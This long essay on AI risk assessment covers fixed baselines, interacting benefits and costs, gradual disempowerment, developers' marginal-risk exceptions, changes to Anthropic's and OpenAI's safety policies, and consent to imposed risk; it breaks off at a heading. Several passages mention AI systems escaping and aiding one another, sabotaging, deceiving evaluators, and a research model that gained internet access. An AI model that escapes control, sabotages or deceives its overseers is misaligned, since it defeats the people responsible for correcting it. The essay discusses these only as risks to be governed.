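Economists encountered the problem of the fixed baseline long before AI. In the United States, a 1981 presidential order required agencies to show that the benefits of major regulations outweighed the costs. Different teams usually assessed each part of a policy as if nothing else were changing, and then someone added up the results. In *A Theory of Benefit Cost Analysis for Complex Regulatory Programs*, Hoehn and Randall (1985) showed that this method must eventually overstate the benefits.

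Their proof relies on people having limited resources. Suppose there is always another proposal that looks worth at least $1 billion when assessed on its own. The sum of the separate values then grows without limit. But the true value of the whole programme, measured by what people would give up for it, can't exceed what they have. If they have $30 trillion, the sum must be too high once there are more than 30,000 proposals, and it will probably be too high much sooner. At least some of the proposals must therefore look better than they are. Hoehn and Randall published a version of this argument in 1989 as *Too Many Proposals Pass the Benefit Cost Test*.

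The error can be large even with few proposals. In one air quality case, the usual method overstated the total benefit by about 35% and the benefit of particular parts by more than 400%.

Hoehn and Randall identify two methods that give the right total: valuing the whole programme at once, or valuing the parts in order, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are already in place. The updated test used the second method for the fifty systems. The order doesn't affect the total, but it does affect the value of each part, because the first system's value includes the benefits it shares with later ones. Among identical AI systems, the seventh fails only because of its place in the order, which gives its makers a reason to hurry.

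Benefits can also reinforce one another, which makes separate tests too strict. Suppose one system proposes new treatments and another runs trials quickly. Each alone adds 0.5 at a 1% risk, for an expected value of 99.5, which is below the baseline of 100, so both fail. If together they add 10, building both is worth 0.99 × 0.99 × 110, or about 108. Even an updated step-by-step test would reject the first system, so neither would be built.

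### Paying to prevent several disasters

Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that preventing both of two disasters can be a mistake even when preventing either one alone would be worth the cost.

In their simplest example, two disasters are certain to strike at a future date, and each would halve consumption. Preventing one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Utility at each date is −1/c, where c is consumption. Jones's models use the same curve when γ = 2, plus a constant that makes no difference here because nobody dies.

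| Disasters prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

People would pay up to 40% of consumption to prevent either disaster, and preventing each one costs 35%, so each is worth preventing when judged alone. But it is best to prevent only one. Paying to prevent the first leaves people poorer, so a further sacrifice hurts more. Preventing the second is then worth only 33% of what they have left, but still costs 35%.

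The same thing happens with many small dangers. Suppose that preventing each one costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%. With γ = 2, it is best to prevent only 17, even if there are hundreds. Preventing 300 would leave people with about 1% of their consumption. In the working paper that preceded the article, Martin and Pindyck (2014) give the basic intuition that a rule approving every precaution that is worthwhile on its own could use up nearly everything people have.

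In the full model, disasters arrive at random and can happen again. Let w be the largest share of consumption that people would give up forever to prevent a disaster, and τ the share that preventing it would actually cost. With γ = 2, the benefit is B = 1/(1 − w) − 1 and the cost is K = 1/(1 − τ) − 1. The best set of disasters to prevent is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s).

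Martin and Pindyck summarise this as "benefits add, costs multiply", meaning that each extra project adds its own benefit to the total but multiplies the whole cost.

One of their examples shows that choosing carefully one step at a time can still miss the best combination. If we give names to its three disasters, preventing a pandemic is worth half of consumption and costs a third, while preventing a nuclear attack or a great flood is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. The pandemic has B = 1 and K = 0.5, and the other two each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. Preventing nothing scores 1. The best single disaster to prevent is the pandemic, which scores 1.33. Adding the flood raises the score to 1.39, but adding the nuclear attack as well lowers it to 1.37, so a step-by-step planner would stop at two. Preventing only the flood and the nuclear attack scores 1.41, but the planner misses this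 combination because it starts with the pandemic.

This theory is about paying for protection, and not all of it carries over to AI. It advises leaving some disasters unprevented because of the cost of preventing them, which is no reason to create a new one. In the two-disaster example, a second threat raised what people would pay to prevent the first from 33% to 40%, because they expected to be poorer and to need the money more. A second extinction threat instead lowers the benefit of removing the first. If there is already a 40% chance that something else will kill everyone, removing a 1% risk from AI improves the chance of survival by only 0.6 percentage points.

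People still can't value a large project without knowing what else they are doing. Martin and Pindyck extend this rule to "bonanzas", such as basic research that makes good events more likely, and the gains from AI would count as bonanzas too. The rule also affects the case for safety spending, because Jones's figure of 15.8% of GDP came from a model that considered AI alone. If pandemics and nuclear war justified similar sums, people couldn't simply add them together. His lower figure of $100 billion a year is small enough for an ordinary separate test.

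How interdependent the risks are also depends on γ. With log utility, testing each risk separately gives the right answer for disasters of any size, because a further 10% cut in consumption hurts people as much after they have given up a third of their consumption as it would have before.

### One bet or a hundred

People sometimes make the opposite mistake of thinking that repeating a gamble makes it safe. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering his lunch companions a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused, because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets.

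The colleague was relying on the law of averages. Over a hundred tosses he would win $5,000 on average, and his chance of losing money overall would be less than one in 2,000. Samuelson thought this reasoning was a fallacy. If the colleague would refuse a single bet however much he had won or lost so far, he should refuse the last of the hundred. Knowing that, he should also refuse the ninety-ninth, and so on back to the first. The argument is valid but relies on a strong assumption. A man who is $5,000 ahead may no longer mind losing $100, and then it isn't foolish to want the whole series.

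The law of averages protects a gambler because later wins offset earlier losses, and it protects an investor in fifty AI companies because a few successes can offset many failures. It doesn't protect against ruin, including extinction, because there are no later gains to offset the loss.

Samuelson's reasoning also works in reverse. Someone who would accept a 1% risk of extinction to make the world 2% better, whatever had happened before, should accept all fifty systems. If every gain really is 2% of the world as it then stands, fifty of them make it 2.7 times as good, and even with a 39.5% chance of extinction the expected value is 163. A high total risk is not enough to show that the separate decisions were wrong. But most people would be horrified by a 39.5% chance of extinction, almost regardless of the benefit. Anyone who is should reconsider whether they would really accept a 1% risk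 for a 2% improvement.

### Harm that no single step causes

So far, each system has had some risk of its own, but two influential papers describe catastrophes that would be hard to blame on any single system.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because institutions need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what companies sell. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, as well as officials, who might refuse an order. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

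If AI did nearly all the work, institutions would stop needing people. This could happen without any AI disobeying. A company would replace its staff because its rivals would undercut it otherwise, and a government would automate its army because its neighbours were doing so. The economy might keep growing while people lost their influence over what it produced. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if people stay comfortable.

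Governments may fail to restrain companies, and voters may fail to restrain governments, because a remedy for one problem can weaken the safeguards against another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty, but people then rely for their income on a state that no longer needs them. Companies that grow rich from AI can also spend the money lobbying against rules that would limit it.

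Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" path, in which a single superintelligence takes over, with an "accumulative" one, in which harms build up slowly and end in a sudden collapse. In her accumulative scenario, set in 2040, fake news has destroyed trust, surveillance has weakened democracy, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered, but this one can't cooperate, and the crisis turns into wars.

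Separate tests work badly for both stories. A test of one company's payroll software would compare the savings with the lost wages. The effect on democracy would be too small to measure, so every company could leave it out and nobody would count the total. Kasirzadeh calls a version of this the "risk fragmentation problem". One group of experts studies bias and surveillance while another studies extinction, and harms can build up between the two fields without anyone noticing.

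A threshold also changes what a record without incident implies. Suppose society can absorb a certain number of such changes before it collapses, and the fatal one is equally likely to be any of the next fifty. The first change carries a 2% risk of collapse. After 25 changes without a collapse, the next carries a 4% risk, and after 40 it carries 10%. Twenty systems without incident were evidence of safety in the earlier example, but here each one brings society closer to collapse. People living through either situation would see the same record.

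Neither paper estimates how likely its scenario is, and both have serious critics. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. The people in them do little to resist disaster, whereas real societies argue, organise and change direction. Jedlička expects anticipation of very advanced AI alone to cause major conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

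This is a good objection to treating either story as a forecast. It is less reassuring about the outcome, since a society can fight hard over AI and still lose control of it. Kulveit and colleagues also partly answer the objection by arguing that automation would weaken strikes and protests. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a protest works partly because the police might refuse to break it up. If they are right, opposition is most effective early, when the harm is hardest to see.

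Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how Covid-19 spread from one region and disrupted the world economy. Covid-19 shows how fast a shock can travel, but the world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe seems more likely to last, because the institutions that would have to reverse it would no longer need people.

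Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is an advantage because it is realistic and helps people see what to monitor. It would be more useful if someone could say what level of distrust or unemployment is dangerous, but her practical proposal doesn't depend on knowing that level. Separate bodies would monitor their own sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. A central authority would oversee the most advanced AI.

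Better tests of individual models would help only a little. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), much of the work of reducing the risks would have to happen after systems are in use, by managing how AI enters the economy and making sure people can still meet their needs. Even if a government approved every model, it would still have to decide how much of its civil service to automate.

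### When each way of judging works

An AI system can be judged separately if it is too small to change the value of other systems and people can notice and undo its harm. A hospital choosing software to read X-rays doesn't need to settle whether AI could cause human extinction. If the software misses tumours, doctors can find out and go back to the old method. Most uses of AI are like this, and requiring a judgment on AI as a whole before approving any of them would lead to deaths.

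When several systems put the same irreplaceable thing at risk, people can still decide on them one at a time, as long as each decision takes account of the earlier ones. Somebody has to keep track of those decisions, and a developer that considers only its own model can't. The method also requires the systems' benefits to be fairly independent, or at least to overlap in a simple way, as those of the fifty systems did.

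When systems are much more useful together, or dangerous only together, people have to compare combinations. Comparing them all exactly is impractical, because fifty systems can be combined in more than a quadrillion ways. A workable alternative is to set one limit on the total risk of extinction and divide it among competing systems. If the limit were 1%, fifty independent systems with equal shares could each add only about 0.02%. Equal shares would be wasteful, since a system that might cure cancer should get a larger share than one that writes jingles.

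Such a limit needs risk estimates that nobody can yet make with confidence, so it would have to rely on rough rankings and leave a wide margin for error. It would also miss gradual disempowerment, because nobody can assign a share of that risk to any one system. To detect it, people would have to watch society itself, including who earns the income, who can still refuse an order, and whether voters can still change a policy they dislike.

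## What happens when each developer counts only the risk it adds?

If every AI developer counts only the risk its own model adds, each can honestly report a small number while the total grows to a level none of them would defend. Extinction risks require a running total, but nobody would be keeping one. Several large developers have written this way of counting into their safety rules, mostly as an exception for when rivals are careless. Anthropic has gone further and dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors do.

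### Compared with what?

Absolute risk is the total risk from one system or from all systems together. Marginal risk is the difference in risk between a world with the new model and a world without it. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London. Catastrophes are too rare to count how often a model causes one, but researchers can give one group of students a chatbot and another a search engine, and see which group gets further with a difficult laboratory task.

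Marginal risk is also the right quantity to consider in many decisions. A model that repeats what any university library contains hasn't made a poisoner's work much easier, even if its answers look alarming.

"The world without the model" is ambiguous. It could mean a world with no AI, with the models of an earlier year, with the company's own last model, or with a competitor's latest. Suppose the chance of a deliberately caused pandemic is 1% per decade without AI. Companies A and B take turns releasing models, starting with A, and every release adds 0.4 percentage points to that chance. Each company has promised never to release a model that adds more than 0.5 points. In the table, "earlier year" means just after the second release.

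| Release | Total risk | Added since no AI | Added since the earlier year | Added since own last model | Added since rival's latest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 2.2% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4th | 2.6% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10th | 5.0% | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Only the first release is within the promised limit if risk is measured against a world with no AI. If it is measured against the earlier year, the third release is within the limit but the fourth is not. All of these releases exceed the limit when compared with the company's own last model, because the rival has released a model in between. But if each company compares its model with the rival's latest, both keep their promise forever, even though the risk after ten releases is five times what it was.

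Alaga and Chen (2025) warn about developers counting only the risk they add in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers use the two inconsistently. They want companies to name their baseline and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

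A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because by 2030 a comparison with 2023 would show how dangerous AI as a whole had become but little about whether one more release matters. A developer needs both this comparison and one with the AI already available, though the second is more convenient to publish.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger protection. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models. The six belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

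OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's rules at the time contained a similar clause and a promise to press the US government for regulation.

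Under Meta's rule, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if some catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, the rule could leave two equally dangerous models below the threshold, because the catastrophe could happen with either one alone.

The companies' justification is reasonable up to a point. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, one company's safeguards protect very few people, and they take time and money. But to rely on this argument, a company has to know how capable the rival's model is, how well the rival protects it, and whether weakening its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same.

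Companies struggle to judge how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A rival's safeguards are also hard to judge because developers keep some of them secret, so a rival can look less careful than it is. Two companies could each conclude that the other was the careless one, and both weaken their own safeguards.

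Whether the total stays the same depends on the kind of harm. For misuse, it stays the same only if the terrorist knows about the weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions. A terrorist may know only the famous chatbot, an openly available model may take hardware and skill to run, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone.

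The argument mostly fails for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes encourages delusions or gives bad medical advice, a second careless chatbot exposes more people to those harms, whatever the first one does. The argument is even weaker for loss of control. If two systems each have a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%, and escaped systems might also help one another.

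Even perfect assessments would leave a problem with incentives, because the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. The AI companies' exceptions allow comparison with the worst current practice, so standards tend to fall. OpenAI's condition that it stay more careful than the careless rival slows this decline but doesn't stop it. European transport regulators also use a relative rule, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, but their standards tend to rise because they compare it with good current practice.

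Courts might not accept the excuse either. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who works in five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can truthfully claim that its own dust made no difference. In some countries, judges would still hold all five liable.

### Two reckless developers or three

The AI researcher David Krueger rejects low marginal risk as a reason to build dangerous systems. He imagines a virology laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its managers then learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Almost nobody would think this made the first laboratory's conduct acceptable.

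Krueger also argues that there are only three to ten leading developers, depending on who is counting, so each accounts for roughly a tenth to a third of the total risk. A tenth of an unacceptable chance of extinction is probably still unacceptable. Krueger adds that companies can pass a test of marginal risk by taking smaller steps. If a regulator cut the limit in the earlier example to 0.3 points, A and B could split each release into two that add 0.2 points each, and the total would rise as fast as before.

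One reader responded with an example in which the rough estimate is badly wrong. Each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of making it safe. The first developer to build one determines the outcome. With three developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and the chance that the first one built is unsafe is 90% of that, or 89.28%.

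| Reckless developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of extinction | Added by the last to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. If two reckless companies will certainly go ahead, persuading the third to give up lowers the risk very little. Krueger accepted the correction, but replied that his estimate works better when the risks are small. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing extinction, the total is just under 3%, and the third developer accounts for about a third of it.

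The example also shows why marginal risk is a poor way to assign responsibility. Each of the three companies can take the other two as given and count only the 2.88 points it adds as the third. Together they count 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 that no company counts. The whole risk would disappear if all three stopped, but none of them would see that by looking only at the risk it adds.

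With a risk this high, even a lone developer should refuse to build, since it would face a 72% chance of dying with everyone else. All three would gain from an agreement to stop, and each mainly needs assurance that the others will keep it. Agreement is harder when the risk seems small, because each company may then prefer to go ahead even if the others stop.

A new competitor can also change how the others behave. If the third developer made everyone hurry, so that the chance of making the AI safe fell from 10% to 5%, extinction would become 94.2% likely, and the newcomer would have added 7.8 points instead of 2.9. A newcomer with a 50% chance of making its AI safe would instead lower the total from 86.4% to about 76%, provided it didn't speed up the others. Many people at safety-minded companies justify their work in roughly this way, because they think their presence improves the odds.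 That is a better argument than saying it makes no difference, but nobody should agree to a 76% chance of extinction.

### "Someone else will build it anyway"

One company's decision often affects when a dangerous system arrives, even if it doesn't affect whether one does. If a competitor would have built the same model six months later, the company that goes first brings the danger forward by six months and leaves six months less for safety research. The most common defence of marginal reasoning, that a dangerous system will exist whatever any one company does, doesn't account for this lost time.

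The defence applies to benefits as well. If a rival would have released an equally dangerous model, that rival would presumably have proved many of the same theorems and designed many of the same drugs. A company that counts only the risk it adds must therefore count only the few theorems and drugs that the rival wouldn't have produced.

The leading companies also help make the prediction come true. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's long review of Anthropic's August 2026 report, describes the ways in which Anthropic speeds up its competitors. They train models on Claude's answers without permission, use Claude in their research, and pick up techniques that Anthropic developed. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to the whole field. A leading company therefore partly creates the baseline that its followers will use to show that their own models add little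 risk.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied each level of AI ability to protections meant to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time. The only exception involving competitors was for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would have consulted governments first. Version 2, in October 2024, kept the promise but added a broader exception for careless rivals.

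Version 3, in February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, justifies this by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen. It now separates the measures it will take by itself from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complains that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

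Anthropic has replaced its old promise with a risk report, published every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Its rules for marginal arguments are stricter than those of most companies. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies its decision by the small share it adds, it must compare itself with competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

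Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors and concern models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match their precautions before continuing.

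Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor can't show that its model is safe. That is arguably the most likely situation, and the one where the original promise would have mattered most. Anthropic can still pause in such a race and would "strongly consider" it, but it no longer has to.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for governments to have the power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The company no longer promises to hold back such models on its own. A rule that binds every developer would remove the competitive reason for dropping that promise. Until such a rule exists, the public has lost a voluntary protection in exchange for more information.

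### How Anthropic weighs benefits and risks

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, covers four dangers: sabotage by AI models, runaway automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and the other three risks as very low.

The report gives both marginal and absolute risk for each danger, but it defines absolute risk unusually, as the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This is a good test of whether one company's conduct would be acceptable if everybody copied it. It doesn't measure the total risk people actually face, because other developers may be more careless.

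Anthropic concluded that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do useful things. The report groups these benefits under especially beneficial uses of AI, making precautions practical, and informing the world about AI. Cures and theorems are not central to the argument, which is fairly consistent with counting only added risk, since another company might supply the cures. But the conclusion then depends on how much good Anthropic thinks it does by being at the front of the field. Nobody outside the company can easily check this, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer.

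By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for harmful behaviour by its own models from very low to low, partly because of what happened during cybersecurity tests. It also said it would treat its models as able to give significant help to people seeking chemical or biological weapons, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It still judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, but accepted that this could change as the models improve.

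The August report says the benefits include Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos Preview, its refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for some safety laws, and its research on the character of its models. thezvi finds some merit in the list but notes that Anthropic can't be objective about it.

The word "low" covers a wide range. According to thezvi, Anthropic gave each capable group a 1% to 10% chance of seriously attempting to make a novel biological weapon, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one group. For ten such groups, the total would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which is the range thezvi reports.

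Someone who gave equal weight to both ends would expect a 1% chance per decade of an attack with a weapon far worse than Covid-19. AI would account for only part of that risk, and Anthropic for only part of AI's share, so the company's marginal risk could be much smaller. But thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance that a finished weapon gets out by accident.

Such estimates also assume that the safeguards are switched on. For almost a year, Anthropic did not apply its biological filters to some traffic from companies that supply human feedback, because that traffic was labeled for internal use. The unfiltered traffic involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse but worried that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

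The same report disclosed Model 2, a system somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic has no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff use Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data. It can therefore add to the danger from automated research even if it is never released.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined the February report's section on that danger, in which Anthropic argued that the chance of a catastrophe was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, although Anthropic had also given METR material that the public couldn't see. The claim could still be true, but when a company replaces a fixed promise with published reasoning, most of the remaining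 protection depends on the quality of that reasoning.

### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research also depends on a baseline. The company reaches the threshold if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI's contribution. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined yearly improvement is ninefold, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold.

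In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared the pace of progress with what it would have been without much help from AI. The July version added a second comparison, with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old speed, but AI restored that speed. This could meet the threshold under the April wording, which counts it as a doubling, but not under the July wording, because the pace is no faster than before.

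Anthropic explained that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't suggest. That reason is sensible, but it is awkward for a company to make a threshold harder to reach while approaching it.

In November 2026 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold anyway. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also found that the August risk report had understated the acceleration.

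Under Anthropic's policy, once a model reaches the threshold, a risk report that covers it needs a full external review if Anthropic removes important information from the public version. The two promises to delay can also apply. But the first requires a clear lead, which Anthropic could hardly claim with OpenAI's strongest models so close, and one careless competitor would release Anthropic from the second.

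### OpenAI's pauses and the European code

OpenAI has recently relied less on comparisons with competitors. In August 2026, it slowed the release of Astra and announced a two-week pause in some of its training. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

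A safety case is about the system itself, so a developer can't support one by pointing to a worse competitor. In that respect, OpenAI has moved towards the kind of promise that Anthropic abandoned. How much this protects people depends on how much risk a safety case is allowed to leave and on who decides whether the case is good enough, which at present is largely OpenAI itself.

The pauses are also modest evidence against the claim that a developer can't stop without falling behind. OpenAI paused twice within two months and remained one of the leading companies. But these were short stops for repairs, and a competitor six months behind can't catch up in two weeks, so the pauses don't show that a company could wait a year.

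Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must set their own criteria for acceptable risk and go ahead only if their models meet them. Williams and colleagues think the code lets a company compare its model with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect it from theft. That is reasonable, because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one anyone can download. Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether a company may use the same reasoning to weaken its safeguards against misuse or accidents, where that reasoning would do more damage.

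### Limits that don't move

Aircraft makers can't defend a dangerous design by pointing to a competitor's crashes. Regulators in Europe and the United States want any failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of less than about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived that limit from the total accident rate. Airliners once had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic faults and divided that rate equally among them.

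Nuclear regulators also use absolute limits. The American guideline is that a reactor should have serious core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. But even a strict limit on each reactor doesn't cap the total risk, which also depends on how many reactors there are. The world has around 440, and if each had exactly that risk, we would expect serious core damage at one of them about every 23 years. Society can survive such an accident, so a limit per reactor may be enough. To limit the risk of extinction, regulators would have to start with the total risk, as they did for aircraft.

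Aircraft and reactor engineers can test many components and calculate how their failures combine. AI developers can't do this for a model that might deceive them, and a risk limit of one in a billion would be meaningless if nobody could tell whether a model met it. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that figure to choose which abilities should trigger stronger safeguards. Day to day, they would test for those abilities, which are easier to measure than the risk. The paper argues that regulators should eventually set the acceptable level.

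A fixed limit would be useful even with poor estimates, because developers would have to narrow down the ones that matter. In thezvi's account, the estimated risk from novel biological weapons, which could kill millions of people, ranges from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 per year. The high end is 20 times the American guideline for damage to a reactor core, and the low end is one-twentieth of it. Under a fixed limit, a developer whose models made such weapons easier to build would have to find out which end was closer to the truth before its next release. Under a marginal test, it would only have to show that a competitor's model was about as bad.

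## Who may accept the risk for everyone else?

A surgeon who believes an operation would add ten years to a patient's life still can't perform it if the patient refuses. Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery but leaves out this rule. He argues that the launch is in people's interest, and on some assumptions he may be right, but hardly anyone has asked the eight billion people it would affect. Adding up the expected benefits doesn't take into account whether they consent.

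In February 2026 Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, accused governments of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). Bostrom responds to the roulette comparison by arguing that people who refuse to play will die anyway. This addresses the odds, but Russell's charge is also about consent. It is wrong to gamble with other people's lives without their agreement, even when the odds are good.

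Nobody can get everyone's permission to impose a risk. Babies can't consent to anything, and if everyone else had a veto, nobody could build a power station or run a bus. But people do seem to treat imposed risks differently from chosen ones. In 1969 the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr compared death rates across activities and concluded that, for similar benefits, people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as skiers do. By that ratio, someone who would choose an operation with a 5% risk of death would accept only about a 1 in 20,000 risk if others imposed it. Psychologists later found that dread and the chance of many deaths at once also matter, which makes the risks of AI harder to accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) draws on Starr to argue that society has never settled how much risk it will tolerate from AI, so developers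 have set their own thresholds.

### Who gains from going early

People's interests differ even if everyone faces the same risk at launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and each year falls by a tenth of what remains. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, a person with ten years left to live does best if the launch comes after about four months, when the risk is still 48%. A person with 60 years left does best to wait almost 13 years, when the risk is 13%. The real gap between their best launch dates is probably wider, because the model's constant death rate overstates how many 20-year-olds die before they are 33.

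Poverty, like age and illness, raises the cutoff for acceptable risk. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cutoff would be about 33% for someone whose quality of life stayed the same, but 83% for someone whose life also became four times as good.

Charles Jones's growth model has a similar implication, although he doesn't apply it to rich and poor separately. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth six years of consumption to an average person, 2.5 to someone who consumes half as much, and 13 to someone who consumes twice as much. If AI raised everybody's consumption by 10% a year, the average person would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7%, the poorer person 4%, and the richer person 0.8%. The poorer person would accept more risk because extra money does more for them, not because their life is worth less. Poor people take dangerous jobs for the same reason.

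*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers giving extra weight to the interests of the worst off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. The worst off have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick have less time to wait for the risk to fall. Bostrom therefore thinks prioritarians should probably want an earlier launch than people who weigh everyone equally. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger.

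Much depends on who counts as badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune and living far beyond it adds little. The young would then have the stronger claim, and the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month from a year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, and it weakens the claim that sick people have little to lose.

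The objection is that one group would gain by risking another group's lives. A dying patient may agree to a dangerous operation for herself, but not to one that would also kill the child in the next bed if it failed. Bostrom works out who is worst off in a world without superintelligence, but after a failed launch the worst off would be the children, who would have had the shortest lives. A prioritarian who looks at how lives actually turn out could therefore want to wait longer before launching.

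The argument also assumes that the poor would get the medicines and the income. Bostrom notes that the leading country's citizens and the developers might gain more than others, but sets that aside. If a launch made only the AI's owners rich, the poor would face the same risk with very little reason to accept it.

### Three tests for an imposed risk

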